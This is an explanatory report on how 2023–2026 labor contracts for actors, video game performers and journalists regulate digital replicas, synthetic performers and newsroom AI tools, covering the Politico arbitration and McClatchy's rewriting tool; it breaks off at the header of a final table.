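The replica rules all depend on a person who can consent and be paid, and a synthetic performer involves no such person. To use one, the 2023 contract required a producer only to notify the union and bargain in good faith over appropriate consideration. The producer did not have to justify its choice. The union told members that without this clause, nothing would have stopped studios from replacing actors with synthetic performers.

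The 2026 contract shortens the name to "Synthetic" and adds a test. Suppose the producers of a half-hour comedy want an AI-generated barista for one episode, a role an actor would normally play.

Producers who want to use a synthetic performer must notify the union, which starts a bargaining period of about 26 days, according to Crabtree-Ireland's interview in *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*, an episode of America's Work Force Union Podcast. In the talks, they have to show that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" to the production compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of an actor, who would have to consent and be paid.

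If the union agrees, the barista can appear on the negotiated terms. If it doesn't, the producers can still go ahead, but the union can take them to arbitration, where damages won't "necessarily be limited" to what an actor would have earned in the role. The summary mentions no power for the arbitrator to remove the barista from the episode.

The comparison with a replica is the strictest part of the test. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap, a Hollywood trade publication, that producers usually justify synthetic performers with shots that would be dangerous or physically impossible for a person. A replica of a union member could appear in the same shots, and he sees very little difference in what the two can do. That leaves few obvious reasons to use a synthetic performer, though one would be to play a character who is artificial in the story.

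But this reasoning assumes that "value" means what the audience sees. Insiders quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* say the contract has no agreed definition of the phrase. If lower costs and easier scheduling count, a synthetic performer will nearly always offer more value than a replica, because it never needs consent or residuals. The value must be "to the motion picture", which favors the union's reading, since saving the studio money doesn't by itself make a film better. A producer could reply that the savings paid for a better car chase. An arbitrator would then have to decide whether that was a benefit of the Synthetic or of having more money.

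Studios can also avoid the test by using a real person's voice, because the definition of a Synthetic excludes any character voiced by a real person. Under the union's explanation of the 2023 version, a studio that hires someone to voice an AI-generated barista must employ that person on union terms, but the barista isn't a synthetic performer. The studio could then do without an on-screen actor for the role.

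### Why the union accepted a test instead of a ban or a fee

Some members wanted an outright ban. Satu Runa, an actor and director who spoke to Truthdig about the 2023 deal, argued that the union should oppose synthetic performers altogether because working with them would normalize them. Part of the union's answer in 2023 was that it might not have been legally able to insist on a complete ban, because AI involves both mandatory and permissive subjects of bargaining and the line between them is unclear. Crabtree-Ireland has since added that a ban would not bind AI companies outside the union's contracts, and that the studios fear having to compete with those companies.

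In 2026, observers expected the union to seek a fee instead. A production that used a synthetic performer would pay into a compensation fund what a union member would have earned in the role. People in the industry called it the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress whose introduction caused an uproar in Hollywood in 2025. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter. They considered the use of synthetic performers still hypothetical, and the studios have long been reluctant to write contract terms for technology that has no established use. The union did obtain a fee in its contract for commercials.

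The studios' reason is a little odd, because a company with no plans to use synthetic performers would never have to pay such a fee. It makes more sense if they wanted to avoid setting a price before they knew how useful the technology would be. The test lets them put that off, but the price could end up higher than an actor's pay.

### Whether an undefined test deters studios

Crabtree-Ireland argues that the vagueness helps the union. A studio can't know what an arbitrator will accept as significant value or how much a loss would cost, and, as he told TheWrap, "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". The process also takes about a month, which a producer must fit around actors' schedules and bookings for locations and soundstages. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, says the vagueness also lets the union and the studios discuss real cases as they arise and write something more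 concrete into the next contract.

Critics inside the union consider the standard too vague to hold and expect studios to test it, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026). They also object to the contract's four-year term because the technology is changing quickly. If the standard fails in 2027, members can't strike over AI until 2030.

Both sides are describing the same uncertainty, which may end with the first arbitration ruling. That ruling would show other studios what kind of argument works and roughly what a loss costs. If the arbitrator read "value" narrowly and awarded large damages, the union would have a much stronger rule than the one it signed. If the studio won by pointing to its budget, the rule would give the union little more than the notice period. The union therefore has good reason to choose its first case carefully, and a studio with a weak case has reason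 to settle.

A simple calculation shows how much the damages matter. According to the agents' summary, one new type of guest contract on a half-hour series has a minimum of $12,889 per episode, subject to general raises. The other figures below are assumptions. In this example, the Synthetic costs nothing to make, the union takes every dispute to arbitration, and the studio spends $20,000 on each case. Expected damages are the studio's chance of losing multiplied by the award.

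**Illustrative calculation: replacing guest actors with Synthetics**

| Scenario | Pay saved | Expected damages | Legal costs | Expected result for the studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One role; 50% chance of losing; damages equal to pay | $12,889 | $6,445 | $20,000 | Loss of $13,556 |
| Ten roles in one case; 50% chance; damages equal to pay | $128,890 | $64,445 | $20,000 | Gain of $44,445 |
| Ten roles in one case; 50% chance; damages of three times pay | $128,890 | $193,335 | $20,000 | Loss of $84,445 |
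| Ten roles in one case; 10% chance; damages of three times pay | $128,890 | $38,667 | $20,000 | Gain of $70,223 |

For a single small role, the cost of the dispute is enough to make the studio hire an actor. With ten roles in one case and an even chance of losing, the studio loses money on average only if the damages exceed about 1.7 times the actors' pay. With a 10% chance of losing, the damages would have to exceed about 8.4 times the pay. The rule is therefore likely to work better against occasional use than against a studio that plans to use synthetic performers widely and has prepared its arguments. These figures leave out residuals and benefit contributions, which would increase what the studio saves by not hiring actors.

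Delay matters mainly to a producer who decides late. Starting the process while the writers are still working on the script may cost nothing. A producer who has the idea a week before filming would have to postpone the scene. If that means losing a day of shooting that costs $100,000, the loss is nearly eight times the guest actor's fee.

Crabtree-Ireland has called the potential damages unlimited. The wording allows an award above the actor's pay but doesn't require one, and labor arbitrators usually try to compensate for a loss instead of punishing the employer. For a larger award, the union would need to persuade them that its members lost more than one actor's wages when a studio broke the rule. The fee would have equaled the actor's full pay every time, which would have removed the savings in all four scenarios without anyone having to win a case.

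### The 2026 vote and the first months of the contract

The talks were calmer than in 2023. They began on February 9, paused in mid-March so that the studios could negotiate with the writers, and ended in a tentative deal on May 2, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The studios proposed the fourth year to gain more stability. *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), from SAG-AFTRA's magazine, says that the union agreed only after the studios had made it worthwhile for members.

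Members ratified the contract on June 4 with 91.42% in favor and a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 17.6% of eligible members voted yes. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) described the negotiations as drama-free and the result as widely expected, which may explain the low turnout. Members were also voting on annual raises of 3% and a long-delayed merger of two pension plans, so the result doesn't measure how many actors were satisfied with the AI terms.

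Netflix has had a separate contract with SAG-AFTRA since 2019 and reached a tentative deal on a new one in November 2026, according to Fuster's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract* (2026).

No dispute over the new synthetic performer rule appears to have become public by early December 2026, five months after the contract took effect. The rule may be deterring studios from using synthetic performers, as the union predicted. But the studios had called such performers hypothetical before they signed the contract, and any talks under the rule could be private.

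## Advertising and video game performers: setting a price on AI performances

Advertisers agreed to a fee for synthetic performers in SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for commercials, a year before film studios refused to pay one. In July 2025, the union's members ratified a video game contract that sets rates for AI copies of their voices, including copies that talk with players live. Both contracts leave most decisions about AI to employers but require them to pay for the uses they choose.

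### Making and using a replica in a commercial

A performer in a commercial earns a session fee for the work, use fees for the periods when the commercial runs, and holding fees that keep it available for later use. The 2025 contract applies this system to digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA signed it on May 8 with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies. The contract runs until March 31, 2028 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). DLA Piper (2025) called it the first major agreement with the union since 2022 that did not involve a strike.

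An advertiser that wants to record a performance to make a replica must make commercially reasonable efforts to notify the performer and get consent 48 hours ahead, or 24 hours ahead for a late booking. If the advertiser first asks on the day of the recording and the performer refuses in good faith, the advertiser can end the job but must pay for the day. The performer still loses the use fees, which can be worth several times the day's pay.

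Consent covers only what the advertiser has described. In the contract's example, an actor in a yogurt commercial agrees that her replica may float, to show how light the yogurt is. The advertiser can then put the replica on a magic carpet without asking again, but it needs new consent to show her meditating on a mountain. Without new consent, it can change the color of her shirt but not her hair, eyes or accent. ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) lists mouth movements as another change that needs consent.

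These rules are looser than the film contract's in that they let an advertiser get consent for future commercials when it first hires the performer. The new commercials must be for the same product line and go into production while the advertiser still has the right to run the original, normally about two years. When that right ends, the advertiser must delete the replica and certify the deletion within 90 days, unless the performer agrees to an extension. A strike over the commercials contract suspends all consent to new replica performances.

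For each commercial that uses a performer's replica, the performer gets 1.5 session fees, plus the use and holding fees that a live performance would have earned. As in the film contract, no extra payment is due if existing pay covers the work.

### What an advertiser owes for a synthetic performer

The fee for a synthetic performer depends on who else is in the commercial. If at least one human principal performer appears on camera, the advertiser must pay 1.5 session fees within 30 days of the first airing. The money goes to the union's health and retirement plans, since there is no performer to receive it. The advertiser also owes benefit contributions on those fees.

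The contract then adds "scale use and holding fees", but it is unclear whether the advertiser must pay those fees in full or only include them when calculating the benefit contributions. SAG-AFTRA's *Member Message Important Commercials Contracts Voting Information* said the deal "removed economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers", which fits the first reading much better.

The *2025 Rate Book* (2026) from the payroll company XR Extreme Reach shows how much the difference matters. From April 2026 to March 2027, an on-camera principal earns a session fee of $855.20. Online use, excluding paid placement on YouTube, costs $1,212.12 for 13 weeks or $3,712.80 for a year. The table adds benefit contributions at the full rate of 23.5%.

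**Minimum cost of one on-camera role in an online commercial**

| Who performs the role | 13 weeks | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Live performer | $2,553 | $5,641 |
| Digital replica | $3,081 | $6,170 |
| Synthetic performer, if use fees are payable in full | $2,796 | $5,297 |
| Synthetic performer, if use fees only increase contributions | $1,869 | $2,457 |

Under the first reading, a synthetic performer costs $243 more than a live one for 13 weeks but $344 less for a year, because the advertiser owes no contributions on the use fees. Under the second, a synthetic performer costs less than half as much as a live one for a year.

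The table leaves out holding fees and credits. The contract lets an advertiser count one of the replica's session fees toward use fees, which would save $1,056, including contributions. The replica therefore costs more than a live performer only if the live performer's session fee can be credited the same way.

The contract also forbids using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". An advertiser that breaks this rule must pay the benefit plans what a human would have earned in the role. SAG-AFTRA's summary for members (2025) lists this payment separately from the ordinary fee, but neither document specifies whether the advertiser owes both. If it owes both, a breach could cost nearly twice as much as a live performer. If the payment replaces the ordinary fee, breaking the rule could be cheaper than following it. The union would also have to prove the advertiser's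 motive, and any advertiser can claim a creative reason.

The contract sets no fee for a commercial with only synthetic performers. The advertiser and the union must negotiate in good faith over the contribution, "if any". This is the largest gap in the contract, because an advertiser owes a minimum payment for replacing one actor but not for replacing the whole cast. Neither rule exactly fits a commercial with AI-generated people on screen and a human narrator, though under the union's summary that fee would also be negotiated.

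Two other options are cheaper than the ordinary fee on its stricter reading. As in the film contract, a character with a human voice isn't a synthetic performer, so the advertiser can pay only the voice actor, about $1,917 for 13 weeks including contributions. Or the advertiser can prompt the AI system with a real performer's photograph and create someone unrecognizable. It needs that performer's consent and must negotiate a payment of at least one session fee, but it owes nothing further under the synthetic performer rules.

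The contract is stricter about training. Advertisers may not use performances in commercials to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent. The rule applies to old recordings as well as new ones, and an individual performer cannot waive it. The writers and film actors only have a right to be told about certain training licenses. However, an advertiser that transfers its rights to a commercial no longer has to ensure compliance, so the union may have to enforce the rule against the buyer.

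### Paying for a replica's lines in a video game

SAG-AFTRA's video game performers went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI. Kotaku (2025) reported that the strike ended on June 11, 2025, while the union's board reviewed a tentative deal. Members ratified the deal the next month with 95.04% in favor, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025). The contract, the Interactive Media Agreement, runs until October 31, 2028. It covers performers, while some game developers have their own contracts.

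The agreement sets minimum rates for replicas made primarily from a performer's work under the same contract. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) explains that for a voice replica, the employer pays a session fee for every 300 lines generated, with a line averaging ten words. A grunt or a monster noise also counts as a line. SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement Wage Table*, which applied to companies that signed a temporary contract during the strike, lists $1,102 for a four-hour voice session. At that rate, a generated line costs about $3.67. Scheduled raises have since increased the minimums.

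This method works because dialogue is easier to count than movement. During the talks, game companies told the union that they lose track of individual performances during development, except for voices and acting in cinematics, the scripted, film-like scenes between stretches of play. The contract's rules on visual replicas cover only scripted cinematic content, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's account of the final text. A motion-capture actor may therefore have no replica rights when a company copies their movements for ordinary gameplay.

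The result must also be "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) concludes that a generated performance appears to be exempt if nobody could identify a particular performer in it. By May 2025, both sides had accepted a passage in which the companies acknowledge that generative AI may affect performers' employment, but it sets no fee for synthetic voices. A game company can therefore avoid the replica rates by creating a new voice, while an advertiser that does the equivalent in a cast of both human and synthetic performers must pay.

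Replicas made from work outside the video game contract, such as a podcast, have no minimum rate for ordinary dialogue, so the performer has to negotiate the rate. Davis+Gilbert, whose clients include advertisers and entertainment companies, expects this to attract producers who want to save money. The firm also warns them that using even a small amount of material recorded under the contract can make the minimum rates apply.

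As in the film contract, the employer generally has to ask for consent again before using a replica in another game, with an exception for franchises. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must send each performer a report on which characters used the replica and how the employer calculated the performer's pay. SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) shows that the union had asked for more detail, including what the company had the characters do. The union argued that without a detailed report, performers would find it very difficult to confirm how a company had used their replicas, because games can offer tens to hundreds of hours of play.

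In the same document, the union explained why it resisted a flat fee. The employers had proposed paying six times the minimum session rate, or $6,612 at $1,102 a session, for three years of unlimited use of a replica in a game. A leading actor whose replica did 40 sessions' worth of work would earn $44,080 under the per-line rate. Because the flat fee was optional, companies would choose it only for performers who would otherwise earn more, and pay everyone else by the line. The union wrote that it had repeatedly asked why companies couldn't pay by use for dialogue they already tracked, and had received no answer. Neither law firm's account of the final contract mentions a flat-fee option.

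During a strike, performers can suspend their consent to new replica material. The employers' offer in late April 2025 would have made them repay part of their fee if they did so. The employers' May 9 offer, which SAG-AFTRA posted as *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), would instead have let companies finish generating material they had already paid for.

### Characters that talk with players

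Games have long assembled speech from recorded words and phrases, which SAG-AFTRA (2025) compared to making a quilt from existing pieces. A character with a live voice replica can respond to a player with a sentence no actor recorded. The contract calls this real-time generation, and a performer must specifically agree to it.

The minimum fee is 7.5 times the session rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. At $1,102 a session, that is $8,265, the price of 2,250 lines at the ordinary replica rate. A popular game could generate more lines than that in minutes. If 100,000 players each heard ten generated lines, the total at the ordinary rate would be about $3.7 million.

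The employers had argued that live speech was difficult to track and pay for by the line, and the union gave up its demand for annual payments. A flat fee is easier to administer, but after paying it the company has no financial reason to limit how much the character talks. According to Slator, performers also can't withdraw consent to live speech during a strike once the replica is in the game. The union had conceded that switching the feature off might be too difficult and expensive. A performer's strike will therefore affect the game less if the live character works well.

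### The AI Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025, during the strike, Epic Games updated its game Fortnite with a Darth Vader character that could hold spoken conversations with players. An AI system imitated the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the previous year and whose family had agreed to the imitation. Within days, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the NLRB against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary. The union accused the company of replacing its members' work with an AI voice without notice or a chance to bargain.

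The union complained on behalf of other actors, who had earned money by imitating Jones's Vader in earlier games. It didn't object to the family's decision to allow the use of his voice, but the family could not consent for the actors who might otherwise have had the job.

The charge doesn't appear to have led to a ruling. The NLRB had too few members to decide cases at the time, and the strike ended a few weeks later. GamingBolt's *SAG-AFTRA Video Game Voice Actors Strike Comes to an End* names Llama among the companies in the new agreement. The legal question of whether an employer must bargain before giving a role to an AI voice therefore remained open.

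The new contract would do little for the Vader imitators. According to Davis+Gilbert's description, it would cover a replica based on Jones's film work only if he had worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years. If he had, the minimum fee for live speech would apply, but it would go to his estate, not to the actors who used to imitate him.

### When a fee protects jobs

Charging a fee equal to an actor's pay removes the savings on pay but not on production. Suppose filming a commercial costs $20,000 on top of the cast, and generating it costs $2,000. An advertiser that pays the full human rate for a synthetic performer still saves $18,000, and adding half a session fee won't change its decision. The same extra fee might matter for a short voice recording, where the actor's pay is most of the cost. Fees are therefore more likely to protect jobs that are cheap to do in person.

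The video game rate doesn't include an extra half session. A company pays one session fee for 300 generated lines and doesn't have to pay for a studio. If an actor normally records fewer than 300 lines in a session, the replica is also cheaper per line. It may still be a good deal for the performer, who earns a session fee without working and can take another job that day. The director, the sound engineer and any actor who might have voiced a minor character get no share.

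The fee for synthetic performers helps fund health insurance and pensions for union members generally, but the actor who would have played the role doesn't receive it. She also loses earnings that could have helped her qualify for the health plan.

A ban would apply however much the employer could save, but if an arbitrator can enforce it only with damages, it is close to a fee set afterward. In the video game talks, both sides had accepted that arbitrators could award only money for breaches of the AI terms. The rule against using synthetic performers to save money has the same weakness, because the contract sets the payment for breaking it. Advertisers can also avoid both bans and fees by producing commercials without union performers, and high fees give them more reason to.

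A strict ban on replicas would also hurt performers who want to license their voices. The union obtained its firmest restrictions where payment would have been a poor substitute. If a performer's replica is used during a strike, the performer is paid for work that weakens the strike. When a commercial is used to train a model, it is hard to measure how much that commercial contributes to the model's later output, so a fee for each use would be hard to calculate. A right to refuse training avoids that problem, though the union still has to find out that training took place.

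No independent study appears to have measured whether either contract has preserved jobs. The union should have some evidence about commercials by the time it renegotiates in 2028, because the benefit plans must send it a report of each synthetic performer used alongside human performers, including the role and the payment. This rule does not cover commercials with no human performers, where the most jobs could be lost.

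## Journalists: newsroom AI clauses and the Politico arbitration

Journalists' unions have mostly bargained for notice of new AI tools and for an editor to check what the tools produce, whereas performers' unions have bargained for payment for AI copies. The NewsGuild represents 27,000 journalists across the US (Ponsford, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, 2025), and dozens of its contracts have explicit AI provisions. The union took Politico to arbitration over such provisions and won one of the first US rulings on AI and journalists' work.

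### The AI terms in Politico's contract

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News formed a union, the PEN Guild, in 2021. In 2024, after 20 months of negotiations, they reached a tentative first contract covering three years, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*.

One clause, according to the union's summary, requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would materially and substantively affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*, a blog post hostile to the company, quotes the other main clause in full. That clause applies when Politico "or its employees" use AI to assist in newsgathering, "such as the collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". Such use must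 be "in compliance with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight". The clause doesn't specify what human oversight involves.

The two clauses have different triggers, so a tool can fall under one and not the other. Software that reassigned editors' shifts could require notice, but the ethics rules wouldn't cover it because it gathers no news. A better search engine for old interviews might change nobody's job, but reporters would still have to follow the ethics rules when using it.

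### The two products

Politico first used its Live Summaries feature during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, and again during the vice-presidential debate that fall. An AI system, called LETO internally, summarized the events as they happened, and the summaries appeared near the top of the homepage. The union alleges that one summary misattributed political actions and used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's Stylebook bars (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*). The union also says Politico then quietly removed the errors without following its usual correction procedure.

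The Capitol AI Report-Builder followed in March 2025. Politico developed it with CapitolAI for subscribers to Politico Pro, its paid policy service. The tool generated 500-word reports under Politico's brand, with headlines and citations to journalists' articles, and no editor reviewed them. Some contained major errors, including invented lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist and a statement that Roe v. Wade was still law.

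The union has dated its grievances over the convention summaries and the Report-Builder to August 2024, but the Report-Builder didn't exist yet, so the grievance over it must have come later. The arbitrator heard both disputes on July 11, 2025, and ruled for the union on November 26.

The full ruling doesn't appear to be public. Politico's defense is fairly well documented because Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, obtained a transcript of the hearing. The arbitrator's findings are known mainly from the announcement by the union, The NewsGuild, titled *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), and from a few sentences quoted elsewhere.

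### How the arbitrator resolved the disputed terms

Politico argued that the Live Summaries were not newsgathering. This is reasonable in the ordinary sense of the word, since newsgathering means finding things out and a summary of a televised speech repackages what anyone could watch. But the contract's examples include recording and organizing information, which is close to what the feature did. The arbitrator reportedly found it "difficult to imagine a more literal example of newsgathering" than capturing a live feed in order to summarize and publish it. That quotation deserves some caution because it comes from Mammoth Times' *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025), a repost of promotional text from an AI company, and does not appear in the union's announcement.

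Politico's defense of the Report-Builder relied on who had made it. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial workers didn't review its output, so he thought the newsroom's editorial standards shouldn't apply. Asked whether he would publish one of the faulty reports as an article, he said no, because the information and its organization did "not reflect reality" (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). MediaPost's *AI Fail* reported that he also said the report wasn't an article.

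This defense was risky because, if the clause applied, Schatz's testimony that no editorial worker reviewed the reports came close to proving the breach. The clause's wording also favored the union, because it covers AI used by "Politico", which includes its engineers. The arbitrator found a violation, though the public quotations don't show how he answered the argument about the newsroom's boundaries.

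According to workers who spoke to Reiber (2025) for *AI in Court*, an article sympathetic to the union, Politico also argued at first that it didn't owe notice for the summaries because they were mere transcripts, which didn't affect reporters' jobs because reporters don't transcribe things. The arbitrator found that Politico owed the union notice and bargaining for both products, so he must have thought that they affected job duties or could lead to layoffs. His reasons would matter to other unions, because many AI products use journalists' work without changing what the journalists do. The union's lawyer argued that a journalist's reputation and relationship with readers are part of the job. It isn't clear from the union's account whether the arbitrator accepted this.

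The union reports two findings on human oversight: Politico posted the Live Summaries without human editing and outside its normal content system, and it gave the Report-Builder's output no editorial review. The arbitrator called some of that output "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. He wrote that AI was clearly better if the goal was speed, but that AI "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

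That last remark got most of the attention, but it's probably the least durable part of the ruling, because it concerns particular products from 2024 and 2025 and a newer model would make fewer such mistakes. Launching even an accurate tool without notice or an editor's oversight would still have broken the contract.

### From the ruling to the withdrawal of both tools

The union's announcement lists the violations but mentions no order to take either product down. Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and would meet their commitments under the arbitration process and the contract. They added that the company had to adapt quickly.

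Politico agreed to withdraw the tools in negotiations over the remedy, which took about six months. In May 2026, The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced that the company would close the Report-Builder and would not revive the Live Summaries. Arbitrators often find a breach first and let the parties negotiate a remedy, deciding it themselves only if the talks fail. If this arbitrator did so, Politico was negotiating knowing that the arbitrator might order something worse for the company.

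The outcome went further than the contract required. The notice clause gave the union 60 days and a right to bargain, but no veto. If Politico had given notice and bargained honestly, it might well have been able to launch both products with editors checking them. Editing would have slowed the Live Summaries feed. The Report-Builder might have needed an editor ready whenever a subscriber asked for a report, which would have removed much of the reason to automate the work. A human review clause can therefore be close to a ban for a product that generates something new for each customer, but only a small burden for one that produces ten stories a day.

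The dispute was also slow to resolve, taking 21 months of a three-year contract. The Report-Builder shut down 14 months after its launch. The journalists hadn't lost any pay, so an award of money would have done little for them.

The union calls the ruling an important precedent. Other arbitrators don't have to follow it, though they may find it persuasive where a contract has similar wording.

### Why "human oversight" was specific enough

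The undefined phrase "human oversight" worked for the union in this case because the contract tied it to Politico's standards of journalistic ethics, and the newsroom already had detailed habits and rules for handling copy before and after publication. Editors read the copy, it goes through a content system, the Stylebook bars certain phrases, and mistakes get a correction. Without those standards and practices, the phrase could have favored the employer, because a manager could say that an engineer had tested the software or that somebody was watching the homepage.

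Because of these practices, the arbitrator could use ordinary evidence to determine whether an editor had read the summary before it appeared, whether it contained a barred phrase, and whether Politico had corrected it in the usual way. He didn't need to know how a language model works or decide what error rate is acceptable for AI. The film actors' contract includes a test of whether a synthetic performer adds "significant additional value", but there are no similar practices for applying it because studios and actors had never had to measure that before.

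This only works where people already do something similar. At the Tacoma News Tribune in Washington State, journalists noticed in 2025 that AI-driven tests were rearranging stories on the homepage. Editors also arrange homepages, but they probably have no written rules for this, and certainly none for showing different readers different versions. An arbitrator asked to judge "human oversight" of that system would have much less guidance.

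The Politico facts were also extreme, at least as the union reports them. Nobody edited the output, so the arbitrator didn't have to decide how much editing is enough. MediaPost, however, describes the Live Summaries as subject to editorial control but updated so quickly that editors could barely keep up. A future case may well look like that, with an editor who approves forty items an hour and catches some of the errors. The company could call this oversight, and the union would have to show that it fell below what editors normally do.

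Another problem with borrowing the employer's rules is that the employer usually writes them. A publisher that wants to lower the standard for AI copy could try to amend its ethics policy. It would have to do so openly, though, and news organizations have some commercial reason not to announce that they are relaxing their accuracy standards.

### What other newsroom contracts restrict

Some contracts specify more exactly who must review AI output. The 2024 agreement at the digital publisher Ziff Davis requires a person to direct the creation of any AI-generated content, "with the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities". An engineer couldn't do this review, and the requirement applies whether or not the company calls the result an article. But the contract doesn't limit particular uses, as Nieman Lab, which reviewed the text, noted. Ziff Davis can have AI write headlines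 or entire articles as long as an editor is involved.

ABC News must give at least three weeks' notice of a generative AI system that an employee may be required to use for written news material or other covered work, according to WGA East (2025), which represents the writers there. The network must also bargain over the system's impact. The notice period is much shorter than Politico's 60 days, and the clause may also cover fewer systems. No journalist had to use the Report-Builder, so a similar product at ABC might not require notice under this wording.

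On layoffs, the contracts range from a prohibition to a surcharge.

| Newsroom | Limit on layoffs | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News (2025) | No layoffs of current staff because of AI | Leave vacancies unfilled; cut shifts for full-time temporary employees with three weeks' notice |
| South Florida Sun Sentinel | No member loses a job because of AI | Lay people off for another reason |
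| CBS News 24/7 (2026) | 1.5 times the usual severance for current staff laid off because of AI | Lay people off and pay the extra |
| Sacramento Bee (2026) | AI cannot "directly" lead to layoffs | Argue that AI was only an indirect cause |
| McClatchy papers in Washington and Idaho (2026) | No use of AI to replace staff | Cut jobs without giving the work to AI |

TheWrap's *ABC News Writers Ratify WGA East Contract That Includes AI Protections* describes the ABC terms for temporary employees. The Sun Sentinel's guarantee comes from a two-year contract with the paper's owner, Alden Global Capital. CWA, the NewsGuild's parent union, announced the contract as the first in the paper's 115-year history.

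The CBS term, reported by WGA East (2026), is the easiest to price. Suppose a writer would normally get 20 weeks' severance. If AI causes her layoff, CBS owes her another ten weeks' pay, so it starts saving her salary ten weeks later than it otherwise would. That might affect the timing of a layoff, but it wouldn't often change the decision. The writer is certain to get the money, though, if CBS admits that AI caused the layoff. A prohibition is worth more to her only if she can prove why she lost her job, and every version in the table depends on proving that AI was responsible.

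CBS employees can also decline a credit or byline when the company uses generative AI on a story, but this doesn't give them a right to refuse to use the tool. ABC's notice rule implies that the company may require its employees to use AI, whereas a studio can't require a film writer to. Mathias Döpfner, who runs Politico's owner, Axel Springer, has told staff to use it in "all areas of work". When employees have to use AI, or might have to, it matters who takes the blame for errors. CBS agreed to indemnify employees who use AI in line with company policy, and the contract in Washington and Idaho prevents McClatchy from disciplining journalists for a chatbot's mistakes.

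### Publishers that want AI rules but not in the contract

At The New York Times, the union has asked for human oversight of any AI use, disclosure of AI use, a share of AI licensing revenue, and a right to remove a byline if the paper used AI on a story without the reporter's knowledge. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), management struck out or altered most of these proposals in April 2026, including the one on oversight.

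The Times's own editorial principles already prohibit using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. So the two sides roughly agree on the rule but disagree about whether an arbitrator should be able to enforce it. Managers say they need flexibility as the technology changes. Tyson Evans, an executive at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, similarly argued against explicit guarantees in a multiyear contract, saying it was too soon to know where the tools would end up. ProPublica's union held a one-day strike that month over AI and other issues.

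The argument from uncertainty is stronger for some clauses than for others. A list of permitted programs would be out of date within months. A requirement that an editor read AI copy before publication is more likely to last, and if a publisher finds it too costly, it can ask to change it in the next contract. Until then, the publisher cannot make exceptions, as Politico tried to do for a product it considered experimental. Managers elsewhere may have concluded from that case that a company can lose an arbitration over standards it wrote itself.

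Both employers have been more willing to rule out digital replicas. The Times proposed not to create copies of reporters' images or voices without their consent, and ProPublica promised its union that it wouldn't use AI to make digital replicas of employees' work. These are easy concessions if neither company planned to make such replicas.

### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

In early 2026, McClatchy, which owns about 30 newspapers, introduced the Content Scaling Agent (CSA), a tool that uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to rewrite its reporters' published articles. A journalist or editor gives it links to one or more articles and picks up to five target audiences. The tool then writes new versions of 200 to 1,500 words in the newspaper's style. It can also write a video script, a bulleted summary, or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More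 Inventory’* gives the example of a Miami Herald article about a supermarket chain that might retire its customer weighing scales. The tool summarized the article, which was nearly 1,100 words long, in 212 words.

McClatchy tells staff that a person must review everything before publication. It also says that the CSA doesn't add, change or invent facts, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) disputed this by pointing to the tool's errors. If editors do review the output, a human oversight clause like Politico's wouldn't stop McClatchy from using the CSA. The unions have instead objected to how the company introduced the tool and whose name goes on the result.

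By the end of April, unions at the Miami Herald, Sacramento Bee, Kansas City Star and Idaho Statesman, and another covering several Washington newsrooms, had filed grievances. They cited contract provisions that require advance notice of major technological changes. McClatchy could answer that the CSA only reformats finished articles, and its executives have called it "Grammarly on steroids". But Eric Nelson, then vice president for local news, told staff in March that journalists who embraced the tool would win and those who were defiant would fall behind. McClatchy would struggle to persuade an arbitrator that a tool with those consequences was a minor change. No ruling on these grievances appears to have become public by early December 2026.

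At the same meeting, Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, said that if reporters' contracts didn't let them remove their bylines, "we're going to use their name". Where reporters could refuse, McClatchy would still publish the AI version, but without crediting them. As a result, the same kind of story carried different labels that spring.

| Newspaper | Credit on a CSA story in April 2026 |
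|---|---|
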